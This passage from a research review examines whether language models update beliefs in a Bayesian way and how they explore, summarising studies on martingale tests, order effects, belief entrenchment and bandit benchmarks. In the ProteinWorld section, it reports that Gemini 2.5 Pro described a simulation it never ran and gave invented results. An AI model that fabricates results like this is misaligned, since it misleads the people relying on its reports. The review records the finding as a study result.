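where o is an outcome, a is an action and V(o) is the estimated value. With a negative β, bad outcomes become more common than they really are, and with a positive β, good ones do. For small β, the value that the agent learns for an action is approximately the average plus β times the variance.

The earlier theory of robust choice altered the probabilities in the same way, but added back the opponent's penalty for changing them. An agent that learns from the altered outcomes doesn't receive this added amount, so when β is −1, it values an even chance of 1 or 0 at 0.269, compared with 0.380 under the earlier theory.

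Grau-Moya and colleagues tested these agents on a choice between two urns, each with ten marbles. White marbles gave a reward of 0, green 1 and red −1. One urn held only white marbles, and the researchers tried every possible mix in the other. At a β of −1, the agents mostly chose the white urn, and as β rose they chose the mixed urn more often. At a β of zero, they were nearly indifferent to risk.

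To study unfamiliar situations, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained 20 agents on the known colours. These agents gave similar value estimates for familiar urns but different ones for urns with marbles of a new colour. Another agent received only the average and spread of these estimates, and learned to choose in situations that included blue marbles, which the 20 had never encountered. When it was later offered urns with yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents, it tended to avoid them if blue marbles had given low rewards and choose them if blue marbles had given high rewards. A similar experiment, in which agents collected marbles on a grid, gave the same pattern.

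These results support the view that Bayes-optimality comes from the training objective and the way training generates experience, not simply from using a network with memory. The same kind of network became cautious or bold when its training changed. In a sense, the agents with altered training still maximise average reward, but under the conditions they trained in. Grau-Moya and colleagues judge these agents by the original tasks, and so call them not Bayes-optimal.

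The experiments with new colours also do not reproduce Ellsberg's puzzle. A Bayesian who had seen unfamiliar marbles give low rewards would expect the same of yellow ones, and so would avoid them. Ruling out this explanation would require paired bets like Ellsberg's, in which the same unknown marbles win one bet and lose the other.

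## How general language models update their beliefs

Nobody trained the language models behind chatbots on a chosen set of tasks. They learned by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, yet they also adapt to examples in their input. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed an explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this line of work in *From Drift to Coherence*, the model infers a hidden concept that summarises the examples and then uses that concept to answer the new query. *Everything Is Prediction* puts the idea in a formula:

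P(next word | prompt) = ∫ P(next word | z) P(z | prompt) dz,

where z is the hidden concept. This is the posterior predictive again, with the concept as the task. Suppose a prompt contains the line "7 → 14" and then "3 →". The rule could be to double the number or to add seven. A model that gives doubling a posterior probability of 0.6 should forecast 6 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If the next line turns out to be "3 → 6", doubling is the only rule of the two that still fits.

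This proposal is harder to test than the claims about small networks, because nobody knows the prior. A string of zeros and ones on a web page might be a record of coin tosses, computer code or a repeating pattern. A model whose forecasts depart from the rule of succession could therefore still be Bayesian with a different prior. Some researchers test for internal consistency, using requirements that hold for a wide range of priors. Others put the prior and all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, so that there is one correct posterior, and check whether the model finds it.

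### The martingale test

An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias forecasts heads with probability 1/2 before the first toss. A head would move the forecast to 2/3 and a tail would move it to 1/3. The agent considers these equally likely, so its expected forecast after the toss is still 1/2, as the martingale property requires. A forecaster that moved from 0.5 to 0.7 after a head but to 0.4 after a tail would fail this test, because its expected forecast after the toss would be 0.55. A forecaster that moved to 0.9 after a head and 0.1 after a tail would pass. Those are the correct updates for an agent whose prior is equivalent to having already seen an eighth of a head and an eighth of a tail. Bayesian agents pass whatever prior they start with, so we can apply the test without knowing the prior.

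Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first large test of this kind on language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The model's prediction for a patient should not depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

Falck and colleagues gave the model a series of results and had it generate more. They checked whether the average of the generated results drifted as the series got longer, which it should not. They also checked whether a generated head raised the probability of heads by the same amount on the next toss as on a much later one, as it should, because it is equally good evidence about both. For comparison, they ran the same checks on series generated by an exact Bayesian predictor.

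The tests covered versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several years old. Given 50 real coin tosses, most models behaved like the Bayesian predictor when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictor in other versions of that test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in ordinary language about patients with a symptom and a disease.

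Falck and colleagues also tested how quickly the models' uncertainty falls. With four times as many tosses, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias should roughly halve. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty fell more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Failures on long series are weaker evidence than failures on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, even a good approximation will eventually err. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 22% chance of at least one error within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100.

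A model fails the test when it treats earlier and later tosses differently. Its forecasts for any particular toss still fit together, because its word-by-word probabilities multiply to give a single probability for each possible sequence. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was slowly changing would also fail. That suspicion would be a mistake for tosses of a real coin or patients in random order. The results therefore show that the models did not make the inference the data called for, but they do not rule out every prior.

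*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues, was more favourable. According to *Martingale Score* (2025), by He, Shirado and colleagues, the coin-flip study found that models start with a biased prior but can follow Bayesian updating if they see many flips. A strong bias of this kind takes many flips to overcome. An agent that starts with 80 imaginary heads and 20 imaginary tails would still forecast heads with probability 0.77 after five heads in ten tosses, but with probability 0.53 after 500 heads in 1,000.

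### What the order of the examples costs

A Bayesian forecast does not depend on the order of the examples when that order is irrelevant, but shuffling the examples often changes a language model's forecast. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, but argue that we should ask how much the order effects worsen the forecasts.

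They measure the cost in log loss. If b is the Bayesian forecast, q is the model's forecast for one ordering and q̄ is its average forecast over all orderings, then

average of D(b‖q) = D(b‖q̄) + J.

The left side is the extra loss from using a single ordering chosen at random. On the right, D(b‖q̄) is the extra loss that would remain if the model averaged its forecasts across orderings, and J, which is never negative, is the added loss from not averaging. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.6, and the model forecasts 0.5 for one ordering and 0.7 for the other. The average equals the Bayesian forecast, so the whole extra loss of 0.03 bits arises because the model's forecast depends on the order.

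Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 on sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the extra loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. But almost any sensible rule gives nearly the same forecast by then, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the models are Bayesian.

Short sequences are more informative. After only four symbols, the smaller model's average forecast was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast but 0.145 bits from the proportion of ones so far. The model also gave about 9% of its probability to something other than a zero or a one. A Bayesian reasoner still unsure what kind of text it was reading might do the same.

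Chlon and colleagues also changed the model's internal activations to test whether it used the counts of zeros and ones. When they replaced part of the activations with activations from a sequence with different counts, the log odds of the model's forecast moved about 88% of the way to its log odds for the other sequence. Random replacements of the same size had almost no effect.

The order effects seem to come from how transformers encode position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbering at each example, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of 21, although the forecasts became slightly worse. In a different task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Small transformers they trained without position information had no order effects.

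The effect of input order varied greatly in practical tests. On a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.002 nats and did not clearly change the accuracy. When models answered factual questions from a set of text passages, averaging over passage orderings reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama.

A model that is close to Bayesian on average over orderings may still be far from Bayesian on a single ordering, which is all a user normally sees. An order effect that adds little log loss can also change a decision. In the example with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, the order of the evidence adds only 0.03 bits. But if those are forecasts of the chance that a lever pays, and another lever is known to pay 55% of the time, the order determines which lever the agent pulls.

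### Beliefs that drift while a model reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they weigh the arguments fairly, we should not be able to predict the direction in which their opinion will move from where it started. He and colleagues turned this into a measure, the *Martingale Score*. They fit the line

change in belief = β₀ + M × starting belief

to many questions, and M is the score. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will move up by 5 percentage points more, on average, than one that starts at 30%. A positive score therefore means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already believed, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

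Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, were tested on forecasts of real events, opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions had a positive score. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. In forecasting, two copies of a model debating each other showed no significant entrenchment.

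Entrenchment was associated with poor accuracy in forecasting. Where the score was about 0.04, the predictions were typically worse than assigning every event a 50% probability. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper reviews, where the decisions used as the correct answers are unreliable.

In this study, another model, usually GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs by reading the reasoning and judging how confident it sounded. Random errors in these estimates can't explain the positive scores. If the judge reads a starting belief as 0.8 when it is really 0.7, the next reading will tend to be lower, which makes the score more negative. Writing style is a more serious problem. A model might already be 90% confident but begin with a balanced introduction, and the judge would then record its confidence as growing when the model had only delayed stating it.

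Kim and colleagues needed no judge because they used multiple-choice questions, for which they could calculate each answer's probability directly. They asked Llama 3.1 the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not guarantee it.

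A model's beliefs can also change without its answers contradicting each other. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a game in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose the model chooses a dog and correctly answers that the object is an animal with four legs. If it then switches to a cat, its answers remain consistent. The paper calls this kind of switch *implicit inconsistency*.

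### Checking stated beliefs against one another

Researchers can also ask a model for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior separately, and check whether they are consistent. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, and estimates that a symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease should then be 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If the model gives 80%, its answers are inconsistent, whatever the true figures are. Chacha Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (2026), using four fixed hypotheses.

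*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a score for this consistency, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, to find out whether it improves with model size. The paper notes that, in earlier studies, larger models broke other rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a related check, in which the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. In the example, the symptom has a probability of 38%. If the model gave 80% with the symptom and 10% without it, the average would be 37% instead of the prior of 30%. The paper points out that passing this check is different from acting on the stated beliefs. A model could act on its stated probabilities even if they failed the check.

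In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used Dutch books to test whether three models gave consistent probabilities for future events in 30 scenarios. The scenarios paired an event with its opposite, described one event in two ways, or used a series of thresholds. Some answers were inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave a 60% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 50% chance that someone else would. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it.

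When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the models were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios in almost every category. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the rate of inconsistency fell to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The researchers suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations.

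The high rates for separate conversations are partly due to a strict test. Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers included some randomness, so a forecaster that said 30% one time and 35% the next would fail. The low rates within a conversation are easier to achieve than they look, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 60% only has to subtract it from 100%.

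### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues next tested how models update their beliefs over a series of experiments. They used two settings:

- In *20 Questions*, the model tries to identify one of 40 target animals by asking yes-or-no questions. There is no outside standard for how likely a yes would be for each animal, so the reference posterior uses the model's own judgments about single questions. This tests internal consistency.
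- In *ProteinWorld*, the model identifies a protein from measurements. The proteins, their attributes and the experiments are all fictional, so the model can't have learned about them in training. The prompt gives the prior and all the probabilities, and there is one correct posterior.

Filbry and colleagues compared each model with two Bayesian agents. A passive agent applied Bayes' rule to the evidence that the model had collected, so any difference between the two came from the updating. An active agent also chose its own questions or experiments, using information gain. They measured the gap between the probabilities that the active agent and the model gave to the true answer. This gap includes the effect of poor experiments that result from poor beliefs.

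Five models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All of them ended at least 30 percentage points behind the active agent in both settings, and the weaker ones almost never identified the animal.

An example from ProteinWorld shows a typical error. Four proteins were equally likely before a measurement of −1.47. The probability density at that value is 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for the second, and practically zero for the other two. The first protein therefore has a posterior probability of 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the right two, but it gave the first a probability of only 0.643 and the second 0.357.

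With reasoning switched on, Gemma calculated the densities step by step and got exactly 0.967. Across all the simple ProteinWorld problems, the reasoning models' posteriors were nearly exact, and the larger of two Gemma models matched the active agent throughout. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic slip or ran out of space before finishing. The models also used thousands of words to recheck answers that were already right. In 20 Questions, reasoning helped all three models that had it, and the larger Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

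In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in ways that leave no formula for the posterior. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on it. The table gives the results for one problem with four proteins:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
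| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

Gemini identified the need to estimate the answer by random sampling. When it could not run code, it described a simulation it had not run and reported invented results. When instructed not to simulate, it used rough approximations and assigned zero probability to two possibilities that had not been ruled out. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could raise those probabilities above zero. With access to code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Its posteriors over the full test were then very close to the reference, and it did as well as the active agent.

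These results also matter for how people build systems around language models. BED-LLM, an earlier program for 20 Questions, uses the model only for narrow judgments, such as how likely the answer is to be yes for a given animal, and does all the updating outside the model. Filbry and colleagues found that three recent reasoning models did about as well when they handled the whole procedure themselves.

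The tests have limits. ProteinWorld gives every probability the calculation needs, whereas a scientist would have to estimate them. In 20 Questions, the model keeps adding new animals to its list, which strict Bayesian updating does not allow. Each setting had only 40 runs per model, and only one model had access to code.

### Teaching a model with a Bayesian's answers

Training a model on examples can also improve its updating. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues used a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommends one and then learns which one the user prefers. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. The assistant has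 to infer these weights from the user's choices.

An exact Bayesian assistant is easy to program, because there are at most 625 combinations of weights. The assistant keeps a probability for each combination and recommends the flight with the highest expected score. Language models that haven't been trained for this task do much worse. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

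Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and others on the flights users actually preferred. Training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations worked better. The researchers also concluded that models can learn reasoning skills from such examples and apply them in new domains.

The likely reason is that the user's choice depends on information the model does not have. Suppose the evidence so far gives three flights probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the user's favourite. The user will choose the most probable flight only half the time, while the Bayesian assistant will pick it every time. With unlimited data, a model trained on users' choices should learn these probabilities, as in the earlier argument about copying an expert who knows the task. With limited data, a model learns faster from the Bayesian assistant's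 more consistent guesses.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the two kinds of training change inside a model. They used versions of Gemma 2 from Qiu and colleagues' work:

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 69% |
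| Agreement if an exact calculation uses the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Correct response after researchers insert a belief | 77% | 52% |

The original model agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, about as often as random guessing would. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it also tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its last.

For the second row, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each model's beliefs about the user from its activations and gave them to a program that calculated the best flight. The program's choices were hardly better than the Bayesian-trained model's own recommendations, so that model was already using its beliefs well. The other model's beliefs contained useful information that its recommendations did not reflect.

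The third row comes from an intervention in which Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 conversations where the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They then blended this average into the model's activations in a new conversation. If the model acts on its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the Bayesian assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. The Bayesian-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time, while the other model scored close to the 50% expected by chance. Inserting the Bayesian-trained model's version of the belief into the other model raised its score only to 61%, so the two models differ in how they use beliefs as well as in the beliefs themselves.

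The intervention worked only when it covered 33 words or word fragments and eight layers at once, and changing a single place had no effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model's beliefs are spread widely through the network and that the model is not a fully genuine Bayesian decision maker.

### Is calculating a posterior the same as learning like a Bayesian?

Gemma reached its answer of 0.967 in ProteinWorld by writing down Bayes' rule and working through the arithmetic. Xie and colleagues described a network that makes Bayesian forecasts in a single pass because its training rewarded them. A model could forecast coin tosses well but be unable to multiply four densities without writing out the steps, so success at one task does not imply success at the other. The failures without reasoning in ProteinWorld are therefore weak evidence against the proposal of Xie and colleagues,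 and the successes with reasoning are weak evidence for it.

A scientist who wants the probability of a hypothesis can use a correct posterior however the model produced it. Explicit calculation even has some advantages, since it works with any prior someone can write down, including one that never appeared in training, and a reader can check the steps.

But explicit calculation needs more inputs than implicit forecasting does. Someone has to list the hypotheses and specify how probable each observation is under each of them. ProteinWorld supplies all of this. A model that can do the calculation may still not do it unprompted. The result is also lost when the conversation ends unless a program stores it, so Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs.

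The evidence on open-ended questions is less encouraging than that from ProteinWorld. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, had a significantly positive Martingale Score on all three topics, whatever instructions it received. This is only one model, and He and colleagues say they have not studied this kind of reasoning systematically. On a question about politics or the merits of a paper, the model has to judge the strength of each argument itself, because the question does not come with a table of likelihoods. A bias in those judgments would remain even if the model then applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

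## How general language models explore

Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models can calculate nearly exact posteriors when the prompt supplies the probabilities. An agent choosing between levers also has to decide which evidence to collect, and a model that does one of these well may do the other badly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose evidence in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In their main problem, one of five levers gave a reward 60% of the time, and the other four each gave one 40% of the time. The prompt described the problem and listed the results so far, and the model picked the next lever.

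In more than 60% of its 500-pull runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 tried the best lever only a few times and then never returned to it. An agent that always takes the lever with the best average so far fails in much the same way. Of the combinations of model and prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried, only one explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each lever's pull count and average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. In 200 pulls, it collected about as much reward as Thompson sampling. The same prompt failed when a raw list of results replaced the summary. For independent levers, the summary is a sufficient statistic, so the experimenters had already done some of the calculation that the agent would otherwise have to do itself.

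The study also compared the models with an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to the average reward of rarely tried levers, as BAMCP does inside its search tree. UCB rules are guaranteed to perform well over long runs, but they are heuristics, so a model that matches one may still do worse than the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Stubborn choices

Newer models have shown similar habits. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 two levers and 100 pulls, with 200 runs per condition. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning.

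In one condition, both levers gave a reward 25% of the time. With the least random settings, each model spent at least 80% of its pulls on a single lever in at least 90% of its runs. This loses no reward on average when the levers are equal, but the models did not have enough evidence to conclude that they were. DeepSeek and Gemini switched levers after only 3% of failures. At that rate, a model would pull its first lever about 44 times before trying the other, typically with 11 successes and 33 failures. Under a uniform prior, those results give a forecast of 0.26 for the first lever, compared with 0.5 for the untried one. An agent that simply chose the lever with the higher forecast, without ever exploring on purpose, would have switched much sooner.

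The other condition, in which the levers gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time, is less revealing. GPT-4.1 earned 73.2 on average with the least random settings, against 75 for an oracle that knows which lever is better. Each pull of the worse lever lowers the expected total by 0.5, so the gap equals about four such pulls. A sensible agent might well make that many while finding out which lever is better. The models also nearly always started with the first lever, which happened to be the better one.

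Raising the *temperature* setting, which makes a model's less likely answers more common, did not solve the problem. At the highest temperature, DeepSeek still stayed with its lever after 85% of failures when the levers were equal. Gemini's choices became more varied, but when the levers were unequal it chose the better one only 65% of the time, down from 98%. Unlike Thompson sampling, raising the temperature adds variety regardless of what the agent has left to learn. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) extends this criticism to language-model agents in general. It argues that they vary how they sample from a fixed distribution, whereas a curious agent would keep improving a predictive model and use it to choose its actions.

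*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between peers instead of levers. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 sent each arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Each model played 30 runs of 50 rounds and could see both peers' records. The models typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and sent it nearly every question after that. In many runs, they settled on the worse peer. The only reference for comparison, a UCB rule, usually ended up favouring the better one.

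An agent can end up with the worse peer without making a mistake, because even if it sent 25 questions to each, the worse peer would do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. Settling so early is harder to defend. In the earlier problem with one untried lever, trying it was worthwhile even if the familiar lever paid out 61% of the time and only four pulls remained. With more than 40 rounds left, an agent has much more to gain from testing a peer it barely knows.

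In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that some of this depends on the options' names. They used three options that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. They labelled the options with random strings in some runs and with "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" in others, either correctly or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives the regret when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem, from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

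| Model | Random strings | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A UCB rule, which ignores labels, scored 0.15. Two of the three models therefore explored about as well as the rule when the labels were random strings, although each condition had only ten runs.

A bad prior seems to explain the failures with swapped labels. An agent that trusts the label "Highest" and receives 25 will conclude that the other options give even smaller rewards and never try them, like the earlier agent that believed it might break the machine. Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when all the payoffs were negative. This would make sense for an agent that expects positive rewards, since a loss then suggests that a better option is available.

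### Collecting evidence and interpreting it

None of these bandit studies compared a model with the Bayes-optimal policy. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that has a known exact optimum and separates collecting evidence from interpreting it. One of four buttons shows red on 90% of presses, and the other three show red and green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one, and only that answer counts. The game blocks up to three buttons in each round, so the player cannot always press the same one.

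Each button starts with a 1/4 probability of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability for A rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.375. If the player sees green, the probability for A drops to 0.06 and the probability for each other button rises to 0.31. Guiomar and colleagues used dynamic programming over the possible beliefs to show that the best plan is to always press the available button most likely to be biased. This plan leads to the right answer in 67.8% of games.

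They then divided each player's shortfall into two parts. Suppose a player is right in 50% of games, but a perfect Bayesian would have been right in 60% using the same evidence. The player loses those 10 points because of how it interprets the results, and another 7.8 because of which buttons it chooses.

People were right in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best language model, GPT-5 mini. For the eight models that played with both low and high reasoning effort, the extra reasoning reduced the loss from interpreting evidence by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from choosing buttons by only 3.0. Several models interpreted evidence at least as well as people, but every model lost more than people did through its choice of buttons.

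The two reductions are not fully comparable, because even random presses give some useful evidence, which limits how much a player can lose by choosing badly. But the comparison with people shows that the models had room to improve. The difference doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort, since with high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote more when choosing buttons than when giving its final answer.

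### Intending to explore

Scientific experiments add another difficulty, because a model starts with expectations about which ones will work. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of completed experiments in areas such as proteins and chemical reactions. In each of ten rounds, the model picked three to ten candidates and then received their measured results.

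Akke and colleagues compared the language models with *Bayesian optimisation*, in which a statistical model predicts each candidate's result and the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule such as UCB or Thompson sampling then uses both to choose the next experiments. They use this method to diagnose behaviour and do not claim that it is optimal. No version of the language models beat the best statistical method on average across the datasets.

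The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore, then compared the ratings with the chosen experiments. Higher ratings were not associated with rarer or more novel choices, and were only weakly associated with wider coverage of the possibilities. The models mostly picked close variants of candidates already in the prompt, and avoided those whose results were most uncertain. For example, changing one solvent in the best reaction so far produces a new experiment, but it provides little information if the result is easy to predict.

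The models also overreacted to new results when updating their beliefs. Akke and colleagues found this using the Martingale Score, which they corrected for noise in the measured beliefs. An earlier study by He and colleagues found the opposite when models reasoned about forecasts and opinions without receiving new data.

### Unfamiliar worlds

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models into three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task except to learn what they could in up to 100 steps. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the listed places, objects and facts, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 28.5%. In the household, Qwen3-4B stopped after 19 steps on average.

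Wide coverage is not always useful, so Ye and colleagues also gave each model's notes on its discoveries to Qwen3-4B and measured how often it then completed tasks in the same worlds. Claude's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested agents that had to collect keys on a grid with hidden rules. The agents could spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 22% to 50% of games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Some agents settled on a theory of the rules too early, and some gathered too little information or too much. The study doesn't compare the agents with an optimal policy, so we can't tell how much of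 their failure came from poor exploration and how much from the difficulty of the game.

The newest models explore better than the bandit results might suggest, but they still don't collect all the useful evidence. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems where a hidden rule determines which of four actions suits each case. The agent can invent test cases, decide how many to try, and see how well every action would do in each. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. On a scale where choosing randomly scores 0 and always choosing the best action under the current rule scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. A Bayes-optimal agent would also score below 100, because it would have to discover the rule and notice the change.

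When the researchers kept the earlier real cases visible, the average score rose by 9.4 points. More evidence helps any agent, but these agents could have collected similar evidence by running their own test cases. How the agents used their tests mattered more than how many they ran. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried 113 cases on average and scored 53, while Gemini tried 88.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 new text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, the way to get promoted is to steal a colleague's lunch. Agents played each game five or ten times and could learn from earlier attempts.

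| Player | Average score | Average of best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 76.2 |
| Best human player | 53.5 | 84.3 |

People tried more varied strategies, while agents sometimes stopped looking once they had found one that partly worked. Li and colleagues describe this as a gap between people and agents, but they also picked the best human player by peak score. An agent maximizing total reward should aim for a high average score, and Claude's average was higher. With so few attempts, the extra variety may have lowered the human player's total reward. Without a Bayes-optimal reference, we cannot tell whether Claude or the human player came closer to the right amount of exploration.

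### Why exploration falls short

The models may explore badly because their beliefs are poor. This fits the bandit results with misleading labels, and it may explain why GPT-4, in 2024, needed its results summarised for it. But it does not explain the button game very well. The best plan there requires only the current posterior, and several models used the same evidence as well as people did when they gave their final answers. While pressing buttons, they either did not work out the posterior or did not act on it.

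Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In one experiment, a model repeatedly plays a two-action game against an opponent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The prompt gives the payoffs and the opponent's past moves. Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes to decode the model's estimate of those probabilities, then calculated the best action for that estimate. This action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

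The probe was trained on the correct answers, so its estimates may partly reflect that training rather than what the models represent. A simple predictor that saw only the listed moves estimated this quantity nearly as well, so the probe's estimates could have come from a count of the opponent's moves. The result for stated beliefs is more convincing, because acting on the estimates the models put into words would also have earned more than the models did. However, the models again had to choose their actions without written reasoning, and they saw the opponent's moves whatever they did. The experiment shows that models can fail to use a belief to earn reward, which is not quite the same as failing to use it to plan what to learn.

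Telling models to explore does not reliably help, which suggests that their failures are not simply due to not knowing they should explore. Choi and colleagues instructed models in larger groups of agents to balance exploration and reward, and these models often did worse than choosing peers at random. Akke and colleagues found that an instruction to explore changed none of their measures of exploration. In the semantic bandits, warning models about the labels and telling them to explore made them try more options, but usually increased regret when the labels were correct.

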